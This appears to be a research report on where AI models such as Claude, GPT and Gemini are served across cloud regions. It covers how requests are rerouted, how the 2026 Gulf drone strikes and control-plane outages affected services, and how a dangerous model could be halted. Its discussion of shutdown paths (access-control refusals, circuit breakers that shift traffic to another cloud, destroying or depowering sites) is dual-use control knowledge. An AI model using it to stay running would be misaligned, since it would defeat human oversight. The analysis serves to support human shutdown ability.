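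Amazon's list of regions can also overstate the number of copies. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's technical page, lists 17 regions that accept requests, from São Paulo to Sydney. Oregon is the only one where Amazon offers to process a request in the region that receives it. Requests sent to the other 16 may be processed elsewhere, so some of those regions may have no copy of the model at all. For example, when a customer sends a request to a region in Canada, Amazon promises only to process it somewhere in North America.

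Customers pay extra for that kind of promise. Amazon charges $10 per million input tokens if it may use any region in the world and $11 if the work must stay in the United States. The price tracker lists a separate European Union rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on Azure that is 20 percent above the standard one, so Microsoft probably runs copies of the model in Europe.

### Stargate

OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI data centers, at the White House in January 2025 with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. A year and a half later, the plan faced serious risks and its backers still had to prove they could build at that scale, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of American trade reporting.

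Axios reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, probably the Abilene campus, which was the project's first. The same chips can serve a model after training it. At sixteen per copy, 100,000 chips could hold more than 6,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

The other big American projects are mostly plans or building sites:

| Site | Status | Size | Use |
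| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Operating | Over 100,000 chips in one training run | Training; possibly serving |
| New Mexico | Under construction (September 2026) | Equal to 5.1 million H100 chips by late 2028 | Not stated |
| Effingham County, Georgia | Planned (July 2026) | 3.2 gigawatts | Not stated |
| SB Energy campus | Leased (August 2026) | 10 gigawatts | Not stated |

The New Mexico entry comes from *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, part of the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers. The figure is a projection of computing power in units of an older NVIDIA chip, so the site will have fewer chips than the figure suggests. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so Stargate New Mexico is another rental despite the OpenAI brand, and Oracle could switch it off.

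In Georgia, OpenAI has contracted for electricity from the local utility but has not yet said how many buildings it will put up, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI намерена построить 3,2-ГВт ИИ ЦОД Project Camelia в Джорджии* (2026). The largest project is the campus OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

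Outside the United States, OpenAI announced Stargate projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom in 2025. The largest was a planned one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. These announcements show where OpenAI hoped to have machines, but they are poor evidence of where its models run today or whether a site will train models, serve them or do both.

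Even the American plans may shrink. After the November 2026 elections, in which several candidates who favor limits on data centers won, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026) describes promises OpenAI made to the towns where it builds. Two of them would help anyone who needed to stop a site. OpenAI will publish its construction plans before it starts building, which makes the sites easier to find. It will also reduce its data centers' power use when the grid is under strain, so each site will need a routine way to turn machines down at short notice. Turning some machines down for a few hours is much less than a full shutdown, but it would give the staff some practice.

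### Gemini, where one company owns the whole chain

Google trains and serves Gemini mainly on its own TPUs, in data centers that it largely builds and runs. Deutscher notes that in November 2026 Google announced another data center, a $17 billion one in Wyoming. When someone asks Gemini a question, Google checks the account, chooses the region, runs the model and sends the answer.

Gemini may well run at as many sites as OpenAI's models do, because Google has cloud regions on several continents and answers requests from all over the world. If one company operates a model at forty sites, shutting it down still means switching it off in forty buildings, but that company can send the instruction to all of them.

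Google could therefore halt Gemini almost everywhere without asking a partner's permission or checking a contract for who has the right to suspend service. Removing the weights would also be simpler, because Google stores nearly all the copies. The main exception is Google's service for running Gemini on customers' own machines (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The same arrangement would be a problem if Google refused to stop a model, or if its own control systems failed. If OpenAI refused, a government could go to Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, each of which can shut down part of the service. Gemini has no outside host of comparable size, so a government would have to compel Google itself or cut the power at each site. A halt would also be harder to verify, because nearly all the evidence from inside the data centers would come from Google, whereas Amazon can independently confirm that it has stopped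 its copies of an OpenAI model.

Cutting the power to Google's data centers would stop much more than Gemini, because Google also uses them for Search, Gmail and YouTube and rents space in them to thousands of other companies. Google would much rather end the Gemini programs and leave the buildings running, and most governments would probably prefer that too. Google's cloud also serves Claude and has begun to serve OpenAI's models, so an order to Google could reach almost all copies of Gemini and some copies of both its main rivals' models.

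## How requests are rerouted between regions

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each answer a request in a different region from the one that received it. They built this rerouting mainly for busy periods, when one region has no free chips and another has plenty, but it also helps when a region fails. A single problem can affect all of a region's availability zones, although they are meant to fail independently. On May 29, 2026, a thunderstorm cut the utility power to data centers in all three zones of Microsoft's West US 2 region, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Attacks can also disable data centers, as the 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites did. Better rerouting makes closing only some of a model's sites less effective.

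### One request through Amazon Bedrock

Amazon calls its rerouting system *cross-region inference*. *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*, an AWS guide for Swiss customers, includes the log of a request rerouted on October 7, 2025. A program using Amazon's Zurich region sent a prompt to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a copy of the model in Spain answered it.

The program contacted Bedrock in Zurich, which made Zurich the *source region*. It asked for the European *inference profile* for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An inference profile names a model and lists the regions where Bedrock may run it, which AWS calls the *destination regions*. This profile lists Zurich, Frankfurt, Paris, Milan, Stockholm, Ireland and Spain.

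Bedrock then checked the customer's permissions. A customer needs permission for the profile, for the model in the source region, and for the model in every destination region, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. Large companies often forbid their staff to use some AWS regions. If such a rule blocks any of these regions, the request fails even if another region could have answered it, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

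After the check, Bedrock chose the destination. It considers each region's free capacity, the network delay, and whether the model is available there, according to AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*. By default it tries the source region first. The log doesn't record why this request went to Spain. Of the listed regions, Spain has the longest network delay from Zurich, so the nearer ones may have been busy.

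The prompt traveled encrypted over Amazon's own network to Spain, where a copy of the model generated the answer. Bedrock then sent the encrypted answer back to Zurich, a step described in HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, a repost of an AWS article. Amazon normally stores none of the text in the destination region, though it may keep some there to detect abuse.

The log entry stayed in Zurich, but one of its fields gives the region that processed the request, in this case "eu-south-2", Amazon's code for Spain. A region that appears in this field had a running copy of the model at that moment, so these entries are better evidence of where a model runs than Amazon's lists of regions that accept requests. According to Dickens in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, the list for those models has more than 25 regions. Each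 customer sees only its own log entries, so a full count of the regions running a model would need Amazon's help.

### Regional, geographic and global routing

The Zurich program used a *geographic profile*, which lets a request move within one area such as the United States or Europe. Amazon has offered these profiles since August 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference*, 2024). For some models, a customer can instead make a regional request, which stays in the region that receives it. If that region is full, the customer gets an error or has to wait.

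A *global profile* lets Bedrock send a request to any of its commercial regions. AWS introduced global profiles in September 2025, starting with Claude Sonnet 4 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). The permission check differs slightly because the customer can't list every possible destination in advance. The customer needs permission for the global profile, the model in the source region, and the model in a region that Bedrock marks as "unspecified".

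Global routing is also about 10 percent cheaper than geographic routing, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, and the lower price encourages customers to let their data leave their geographic area.

The two types of profile would also behave differently in a long crisis. Amazon never changes the list of regions in a geographic profile. If it lost several European regions and opened a new one, customers would have to switch to a new profile before their requests could go to the new region. The list in a global profile grows as Amazon adds regions, and customers don't have to do anything.

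Google and Microsoft sell much the same choices under other names:

| Where the work may go | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One region, or close to it | In-region request | Regional endpoint | Standard deployment |
| One wider area | Geographic profile | Multi-region endpoint | Data-zone deployment |
| Anywhere | Global profile | Global endpoint | Global deployment |

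On Google Cloud, the global endpoint sends a request for Claude to a region with free chips. If the region in Iowa is full, for example, the request may go to Belgium (Larbi and Nardini, 2026, *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*). In April 2026, Google added multi-region endpoints for Claude, for customers who want this rerouting while keeping their data in the United States or the European Union. *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI* (Lyall and Li, 2026) describes them as a "middle ground".

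Google's users get less information than Amazon's about where their requests are processed. In a guide to its own models, Google Cloud warns that customers of the global endpoint can't control or know which region processes a request. Google makes no promise about location for Claude's global endpoint either.

Microsoft's global deployments can use any Azure region, while its data zones keep processing within an area larger than a single region. In May 2026 the European zone covered regions in nine countries. Microsoft reserves the right to add more without notice, whereas Amazon's lists of European regions are fixed. Microsoft has since added a zone for Asia and the Pacific.

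A "regional" service may not guarantee that a request is processed in the region the customer chose. In Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*, Google promises only that a request to its Iowa region will stay within the United States. Microsoft's standard deployments also allow work to move between regions in the same geography, according to text that Timewell, a Japanese site, copied from Microsoft's documentation in September 2026. Closing one region might therefore not stop even the requests that customers addressed to it.

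### What the detour costs in time

AWS measured network delays between Zurich and the other six regions on the European list, ranging from 5 milliseconds for Milan to 29 for Spain. A large model takes seconds to write an answer, so users wouldn't notice the added delay.

Longer detours take more time. In April 2026 an engineer writing as chaosreload, in *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测*, made 1,260 test calls from six Amazon regions. The calls asked two models to explain cloud computing in three sentences. These are the median times for a complete answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in milliseconds:

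| Source region | Global profile | Geographic profile | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 2,509 | 2,538 | −28 |
| Oregon | 2,554 | 2,603 | −49 |
| Frankfurt | 2,788 | 2,473 | +315 |
| Tokyo | 2,710 | 2,215 | +496 |
| Sydney | 2,792 | 2,405 | +387 |

Global routing made no real difference to delays for calls from the United States but added between a third and half a second elsewhere. The engineer suspected that requests from Europe and Asia were going to American regions but didn't check the logs. The figures are rough because each combination of region and profile had only 30 calls. Some calls also took far longer than was typical, including at least one global call from Singapore that took more than 44 seconds.

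Half a second is a small price for an answer that would otherwise not come at all.

### What happens automatically, and what the customer must arrange

When a region runs short of chips, the cloud provider automatically sends requests to another region if the customer has chosen a global or geographic option. The customer's program doesn't change, and the customer may never know that a request was moved.

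Rerouting is harder when the region that receives the requests fails. On Azure, a global deployment still belongs to a particular region, and Microsoft warns that an interruption there affects all the traffic that first goes to that region. The chips that would have computed the answer may be running normally in another country, but the request can't reach them. In its guide to handling outages, Microsoft says that Foundry "doesn't provide automatic failover or disaster recovery".

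Microsoft therefore advises customers to set up the model in two regions and put a *gateway* in front. A gateway is a program that receives all of a company's AI requests and routes each one to a region. It usually includes a *circuit breaker*, which stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing and tries it again later. Microsoft estimates that recovery takes minutes if everything is already running in both regions, 30 minutes to 2 hours if only the essential parts are ready in the second region, and 2 to 8 hours if staff have to deploy the models first.

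Bedrock probably has the same weak point. The customer's program calls a named source region, and Bedrock checks permissions there before it chooses a destination. If Bedrock's front end in Virginia stops responding, the program has to call another region, such as Ohio. Google's global endpoint avoids this problem because its address doesn't name a region, and Google accepts the connection as close to the user as it can.

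None of these systems moves a request to a rival's cloud. A customer that wants this needs its own software. The workplace messaging company Slack, for example, first ran its AI features on Amazon and added Google's Vertex AI in early 2026. It built a routing layer that gives its programmers one interface for both clouds and includes an automated circuit breaker, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack AI* (2026). After a failure, the circuit breaker gradually returns traffic to the recovered service.

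Slack moved to multiple clouds to depend less on one provider and to use models that only one cloud offered. InfoQ's *Slack Outlines Four-Phase Journey to a Multi-Cloud AI Serving Platform* (2026) reports that the move improved quality on complex reasoning by about 10 percent and cut the delay for short prompts by about 67 percent. Gains like these give companies a reason to set up a second cloud even if they never expect an outage. A company without software to reroute requests between clouds would need its engineers to make the switch by hand.

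| Problem | Who moves the request |
| --- | --- |
| A region runs out of free chips | The cloud, if the customer chose a global or geographic option |
| The region that receives requests fails | The customer's software on Bedrock and Azure; Google on its global endpoint |
| A whole cloud fails or refuses the model | The customer's software |
| Every permitted region fails | Nobody |

The last row matters most to customers with *residency rules*, which require their data to stay in a certain country or area. In August 2026 Amazon began offering two GPT-5.6 models to customers who must keep their processing in India. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) names Mumbai and Hyderabad as regions that can process these customers' requests. If Amazon lost both regions, a bank with such a rule might get no answers even if copies of the model in Singapore or Virginia were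 idle.

Residency rules can also block a move to another cloud. A European company that uses Claude on Bedrock might want Foundry as a backup, which would work technically. But the company might not be allowed to use it, because Foundry still lacked European residency guarantees for Claude in July 2026 (InfoQ, 2026).

### How many regions a service can lose

Rerouting works only if the remaining regions have room for the extra work. Suppose a model runs in *N* regions of equal size, and each is busy to the same degree. Call that degree *u*, the *utilization*, where 0.7 means that 70 percent of the capacity is in use. If each region has a capacity of 1, total demand is *N* × *u*. After the loss of *k* regions, the remaining capacity is *N* − *k*. The service can still answer everyone only if

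u ≤ (N − k) / N

If utilization is higher than that, the share of demand that the service can still meet is

(N − k) / (N × u)

With ten regions at 70 percent, demand equals the full capacity of seven regions. Losing three leaves seven, which are then exactly full. Losing five leaves capacity for five sevenths of the demand, or about 71 percent. A busier service suffers sooner:

| Regions lost, out of ten | Demand served at 70% utilization | Demand served at 90% utilization |
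| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% (exactly full) |
| 3 | 100% (exactly full) | 78% |
| 5 | 71% | 56% |
| 7 | 43% | 33% |
| 9 | 14% | 11% |

A service that loses regions therefore slows down long before it stops. With half the regions gone, some users would wait longer and others would get error messages. Customers who pay for reserved capacity would probably notice least, because clouds keep that capacity apart from public traffic. With nine of ten regions gone, the service would be useless to most of its customers, but the model would still answer one request in seven. Losing nine regions would not be enough to stop a dangerous model, because whoever controls the last one could still use all of its capacity for one task.

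Regions differ in size, so the effect of losing one depends on its share of the service's capacity. If one metropolitan area held 40 percent of a developer's chips, and the chips were running at 70 percent utilization, losing that area would leave enough capacity to serve 86 percent of demand. Such concentration is plausible, since Anthropic rents a lot of computing around Memphis.

Residency rules make the margin smaller because they divide the service into separate pools, and the same number of chips gives more protection in one large pool than in several small ones. If India's requests can use only two equal regions, *N* is 2, and both must stay at or below 50 percent utilization for one to cover the loss of the other. An American profile with three regions can run at up to 67 percent, and the European profile with seven at up to 86 percent.

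Spare capacity is also limited because chips are scarce and idle machines are expensive. Slack listed idle machines among the main costs of running its own AI service. In April 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at more than three times its level at the end of 2025, the company told Fortune (2026) that more capacity would come online in the following months. A service growing that fast and waiting for more capacity may run close to full at busy hours, when losing even one region in ten could force it to turn users away.

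Rerouting requests can add to the load. Clouds often keep a *cache* of intermediate results for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions. Google tries to send each request to the region with the matching cache, and uses the next available region if that one is full, according to *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI* (Yao and Pareek, 2025). If a region fails, its caches are lost, and the other regions must process that text again when they are busiest.

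Developers have one large reserve, the chips they use for training and research. Anthropic could pause that work and use many of those chips to serve customers. This would take time, and some chips would be in the wrong place for customers whose data must stay in a particular region, but it could cover a much larger loss than the spare capacity on the chips already serving customers.

### When the copies stopped being interchangeable

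Rerouting preserves answer quality only if every copy of the model answers equally well. For several weeks in August and September 2025, some copies of Claude gave worse answers, although Claude stayed online throughout. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs.

The first bug was in the routing. On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The problem grew after August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers (InfoQ, 2025).

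The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one. Some users could therefore get repeated bad answers while most people noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The other two bugs affected Google's TPU chips. On August 25 Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some TPU servers, which caused errors as the models chose each token. The errors affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's software into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes caused errors in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

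Claude ran on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, each with its own software, so the symptoms differed between platforms. This produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Two copies of a model with identical weights can give different answers if they run on different software, so suddenly moving a service to another type of chip could keep it running but make it less reliable.

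Using several clouds contained the routing bug but also slowed its repair. The bug affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock at its peak, and less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic had a fix on September 4 and finished installing it on its own service and Vertex AI on September 16, and on Bedrock on September 18. An emergency stop should be much faster, since nobody would have to test whether the answers are still good, but it would have to reach the same separate services.

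### Refusing a model in every region at once

The software that reroutes requests when a region fails can also block customers' access to a model everywhere in that cloud. An Amazon customer can already do this on a small scale by adding a single rule to its account that denies any Bedrock request using a global profile. The rule applies in all of Amazon's commercial regions, and the customer doesn't need to know which ones have copies of the model, because Bedrock checks permissions before it chooses a region.

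Amazon runs that check for every customer, so it could refuse a model to all of them in the same way. The refusal would have to cover regional requests and geographic profiles as well as the global profile, but all of these pass through Amazon's own control plane. Google and Microsoft could do the same for their endpoints and deployments. A drawback of central control is that a fault in shared software can stop many regions that are otherwise working.

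A cloud provider that refuses to serve a model withdraws it only from its own cloud. A customer with a setup like Slack's has a circuit breaker that may treat the refusal as an outage and send requests to copies of the model on another company's cloud. If Amazon alone withdrew Claude, some of Amazon's Claude traffic would probably move to Google within minutes. Both companies would have to withdraw the model at about the same time to keep it from those customers.

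## The 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Persian Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes crippled both AWS regions there, and six months later Amazon still could not say when it would restore them.

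### The first 36 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against American allies in the Gulf. At about 12:30 UTC on March 1 (4:30 p.m. local time), "objects" hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to Amazon's public status posts, which are copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The fire department shut off the building's power and generators while it fought the fire, which halted the whole site and didn't require Amazon's agreement. Five hours later, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn them back on.

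The building belonged to one of the UAE region's three availability zones, and at first the other two took over as intended. Within three hours Amazon had moved most of its services' traffic out of the damaged zone. Amazon said customers who already ran their programs in several zones were unaffected.

The outages spread the next morning. Amazon began investigating errors in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC and reported new trouble in the UAE three minutes later, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). One zone in Bahrain had lost power, and so had a second zone in the UAE, about 17 hours after the first UAE zone. Amazon called these "localized" power issues until that night, when it confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE buildings directly and that another had landed near its Bahrain building. The confirmation came nearly 36 hours after Amazon's first report, according to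 The Stack.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts work for the American military there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

### Why the spare zones were not enough

Availability zones protect against accidents because separate accidents seldom happen at the same time. Suppose each zone is out of action for a share *p* of the time, for unrelated reasons. The share of the time when at least two of three zones are down is then

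3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each of a region's three zones is down 0.1 percent of the time, and the outages have unrelated causes, two zones will be down together about three millionths of the time, or a minute and a half per year. But an attack can disable several zones at once. Suppose that one attack per century disables two zones for six months. On average, the region would then lack two zones 0.5 percent of the time, more than 1,600 times as much as from accidents alone. Making each zone more reliable would barely help. The zones of a region are fairly close together so that they can exchange data quickly, which also puts them within range of the same drones.

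Amazon built its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone. S3 worked normally after the first strike, but many attempts to save or fetch files failed after a second zone went down. By March 3 customers could save new files and retrieve them, but full access to older files required repairs to the damaged sites. Amazon's DynamoDB database was also failing often, and many other services depend on S3 or DynamoDB.

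The third UAE zone was still running, but customers could not start new virtual machines there. Even without that limit, it would probably have struggled to carry the whole region's work. By the same formula as for lost regions, a region with three equal zones can lose two and still serve everyone only if each was at most one-third busy. Amazon had warned of delays in the remaining zones after the first strike, when only one zone was lost.

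### What went down, and who could leave

By March 3, at least 25 Amazon services were disrupted and at least 34 degraded, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down and that three large UAE banks had significant outages. StatusGator's *AWS Middle East data center strikes* counts 92 online services that publicly reported problems, including Slack and Snowflake.

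Amazon's advice became more urgent as the damage spread. On March 1 it suggested that customers use another zone, or another region if possible. On March 2 it told them to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". By March 3 it strongly recommended moving everything out of the Middle East, to the United States, Europe or Asia.

Leaving was harder for customers because some of the tools they needed to move had also failed. Amazon's backup service was impaired, according to an Amazon message that the security company Securiti passed on to its own customers in *Major Service Disruption* (2026). Amazon said it was giving priority to repairing these tools.

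Residency rules barred many government agencies, banks and hospitals from moving their data out of the country, and Christian writes that they had to put up with the downtime. They might have moved to a different company's cloud in the same country, but only if they had a usable copy of their data and software ready to run there. For Slack customers whose data was stored in Dubai, messaging still worked but searches failed. Outage Roundup (2026) reports that Slack's parent company, Salesforce, made extra backups of its UAE customers' data in Sweden, so the rules evidently did not keep everyone's data in the country. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to change these laws to allow backups abroad.

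### Six months without a recovery

On March 1, Amazon expected recovery to take "multiple hours". On March 2, it expected recovery to take at least a day, and in a later post, which Sentivel archived, it estimated several months.

Amazon's Bahrain region had another disruption later in March. Amazon's dashboard did not list it as a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. Amazon blamed the conflict and said many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. On March 3, Amazon had reported damage at only one Bahrain site, but by September it was describing damage across several zones, so the region had probably been hit again in between.

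| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 3 | Two of three zones badly impaired | Damage at one site |
| Late May | Some customers' services still completely down | Still disrupted |
| September 3 | Significant problems continue | Not operational |
| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone hit is lost | Data held only in this region is lost |

The late May entry comes from *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026), a report by the monitoring company Grafana on its own UAE service. The September 3 entry comes from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), in which the database company MongoDB wrote that its customers could not move their Bahrain systems to another region or restore them from backups. MongoDB marked the incident as resolved that day to tidy up its status page, but said in the same post that the problem was continuing. Pingoru's tracker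 had listed the Bahrain incident as resolved since April 21.

On September 15 Amazon gave up on restoring data that existed only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain, where the damage went beyond what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Amazon's list of affected zones now included even the UAE zone that had kept running in early March. In a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon said most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months".

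### AI models in the damaged regions

Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, opened in the UAE in September 2025 and in Bahrain that November. On February 24, 2026, five days before the first strike, Amazon began offering global routing for five Claude models in both regions, according to Provenance Brief's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* (2026).

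Amazon's announcement, reposted in full in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models*, presents the service as a way to handle busy periods such as Ramadan and major shopping events, not wars. It lists the UAE and Bahrain as places where requests could enter, but identifies the places that might process them only as "Commercial Regions". It is therefore not known whether either Gulf region had a running copy of Claude, or whether the drones destroyed any.

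There is also no clear public record of what happened to Bedrock. Amazon's archived posts from those days discuss storage, databases and computing, but not Bedrock. IsDown's long list of affected services includes SageMaker, which customers use to train and run their own models, but also omits Bedrock. Its absence from both is weak evidence that it kept working. Even with global routing, requests had to enter through the Gulf region, where much of the software was failing, so a customer there may have lost access to Claude.

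Such a customer could probably have fixed the problem quickly. In Amazon's sample program for Gulf customers, the region is a single setting, and the name of the Claude profile begins with "global" and doesn't mention the Gulf. A programmer whose company had permission to use Frankfurt could have changed only the region setting.

A widely hosted AI model is one of the hardest things in a data center to get rid of by destroying the building, because every site that hosts the model has the same weights. If a site with a copy of Claude burns down, Amazon loses expensive machines but nothing it needs to run Claude elsewhere. A bank's account records are much harder to move than a model, because the only up-to-date copy may be in the damaged buildings.

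### The Claude outage on March 2

Claude went down around the world on March 2, about six hours after the second round of failures in the Gulf, and a rumor spread that the drone strikes had caused the outage. Anthropic's website and login system failed first. Its status report, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), at first described the programming interface as working normally, though some of its functions failed later. Anthropic fixed the problem in about four hours, and its report does not mention the strikes.

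The rumor that the drone strikes caused Claude's outage was probably wrong. The software developer Ruohang Feng argues in *Claude's Global Outage* that if drones had destroyed machines running Claude, the programming interface should have failed first. Feng instead blames a rush of new users. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and the Claude app was at the top of Apple's App Store. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand" and that businesses with Claude built into their own systems were unaffected.

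Feng also points out that Amazon's trouble began much earlier than Claude's. That is true of the first strike but not of the second UAE zone or Bahrain, so the timing is weak evidence. Claude's recovery is better evidence, because it came the same afternoon, while the damaged Gulf zones were still without power. Claude could evidently run without them. It was also not very surprising that an outage coincided with the strikes, since Outage Roundup counted 40 incidents at Anthropic in the surrounding two weeks, or nearly three a day.

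### Destroying sites as a way to stop a model

Damage to three buildings crippled the UAE region and started the failure of the one in Bahrain. An attacker can therefore stop a cloud region without hitting every building in it, because services in the surviving zones may depend on the zones that were lost. But customers could restart in Europe, the United States or Asia, and Claude kept answering requests from elsewhere.

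Iran may have hoped to disrupt American military computing, but there is no public sign that it succeeded. The American military used Amazon's cloud for an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the military keeps its more sensitive work in facilities inside the United States.

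To halt a model like Claude by force, an attacker would have to strike data centers in every region with a copy, and would cut off banks, shops and perhaps hospitals each time. Amazon can use its access controls to block all its customers from using a model without disrupting those services. Force would make more sense if the host refused to cooperate or the access controls no longer worked. Even then, cutting the power would stop the machines as surely as a drone strike, and the owner could restore the other services afterwards.

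The strikes were also an easy test for the AI companies, because so little of their computing was in the Gulf. Bahrain, the UAE and four neighboring states have a combined 2.0 gigawatts of data center capacity for all companies and all kinds of computing, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The campus OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy is planned to be five times as large. When Amazon's sites went offline, the other regions probably had very little extra AI work to take over. They would have far more after an attack on the data centers around Memphis or in Northern Virginia. The damage might also spread further than it did from the Gulf, because some of Amazon's regions run software that the others depend on.

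## Software faults that stopped many regions at once

Northern Virginia is the clearest case of a region that others depend on. In October 2025 a software fault there kept some customers from signing in to Amazon's cloud in other parts of the world. Four months earlier, a fault at Google had caused errors in every Google Cloud region within minutes. In both cases, part of the control plane failed, the shared software that checks and routes requests. Neither fault damaged a data center, and most machines already running carried on.

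If an accident can shut down a service in every region at once, someone might be able to do the same on purpose to stop a dangerous model. Incident reports from Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how fast a deliberate shutdown could work and what it would leave running.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google uses a program called Service Control to check that a customer making a request has permission and has not exceeded its *quota*, the limit on how much of a service it may use. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database of policies, but quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every policy change to all the databases almost instantly.

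Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to a feature that Google added to Service Control on May 29. Google installed the new code one region at a time, which normally catches mistakes before they spread. The fault went undetected because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the installation.

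Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, and the policy reached every region's database within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that wasn't there, and crashed. When it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Without Service Control, Google rejected requests to services that were otherwise working. Its list of affected products has 76 entries for Google Cloud and 10 for its office software, including Gmail. The list includes the interface that Google Cloud customers use to access Gemini.

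Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. They had built a switch, called a "red button", into the new feature to turn off that check. The switch was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40.

The smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, one of the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Programmers usually prevent this by making each program wait a random time before it tries again, but Service Control didn't do that. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some queries to other databases, and Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

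Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models, took the longest to recover. Some models kept returning errors through the afternoon, and Google didn't finish restoring capacity in Belgium and Singapore until 6:18 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the outage began. The report doesn't explain why, but the delay suggests that some model servers had stopped or lost capacity, even though the original fault was only in the check on requests.

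Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reports that the booking company noticed a problem about 40 minutes after the outage began and at first thought its own systems were fine. Eighteen minutes later, the company reported that online orders and payments were failing.

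### Amazon, October 20, 2025

Amazon's outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use for their own records. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These addresses change all the time as Amazon adds machines and replaces broken ones, so software keeps the directory up to date.

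AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this software works. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans. Each copy runs in a different availability zone so that updates can continue if a zone fails.

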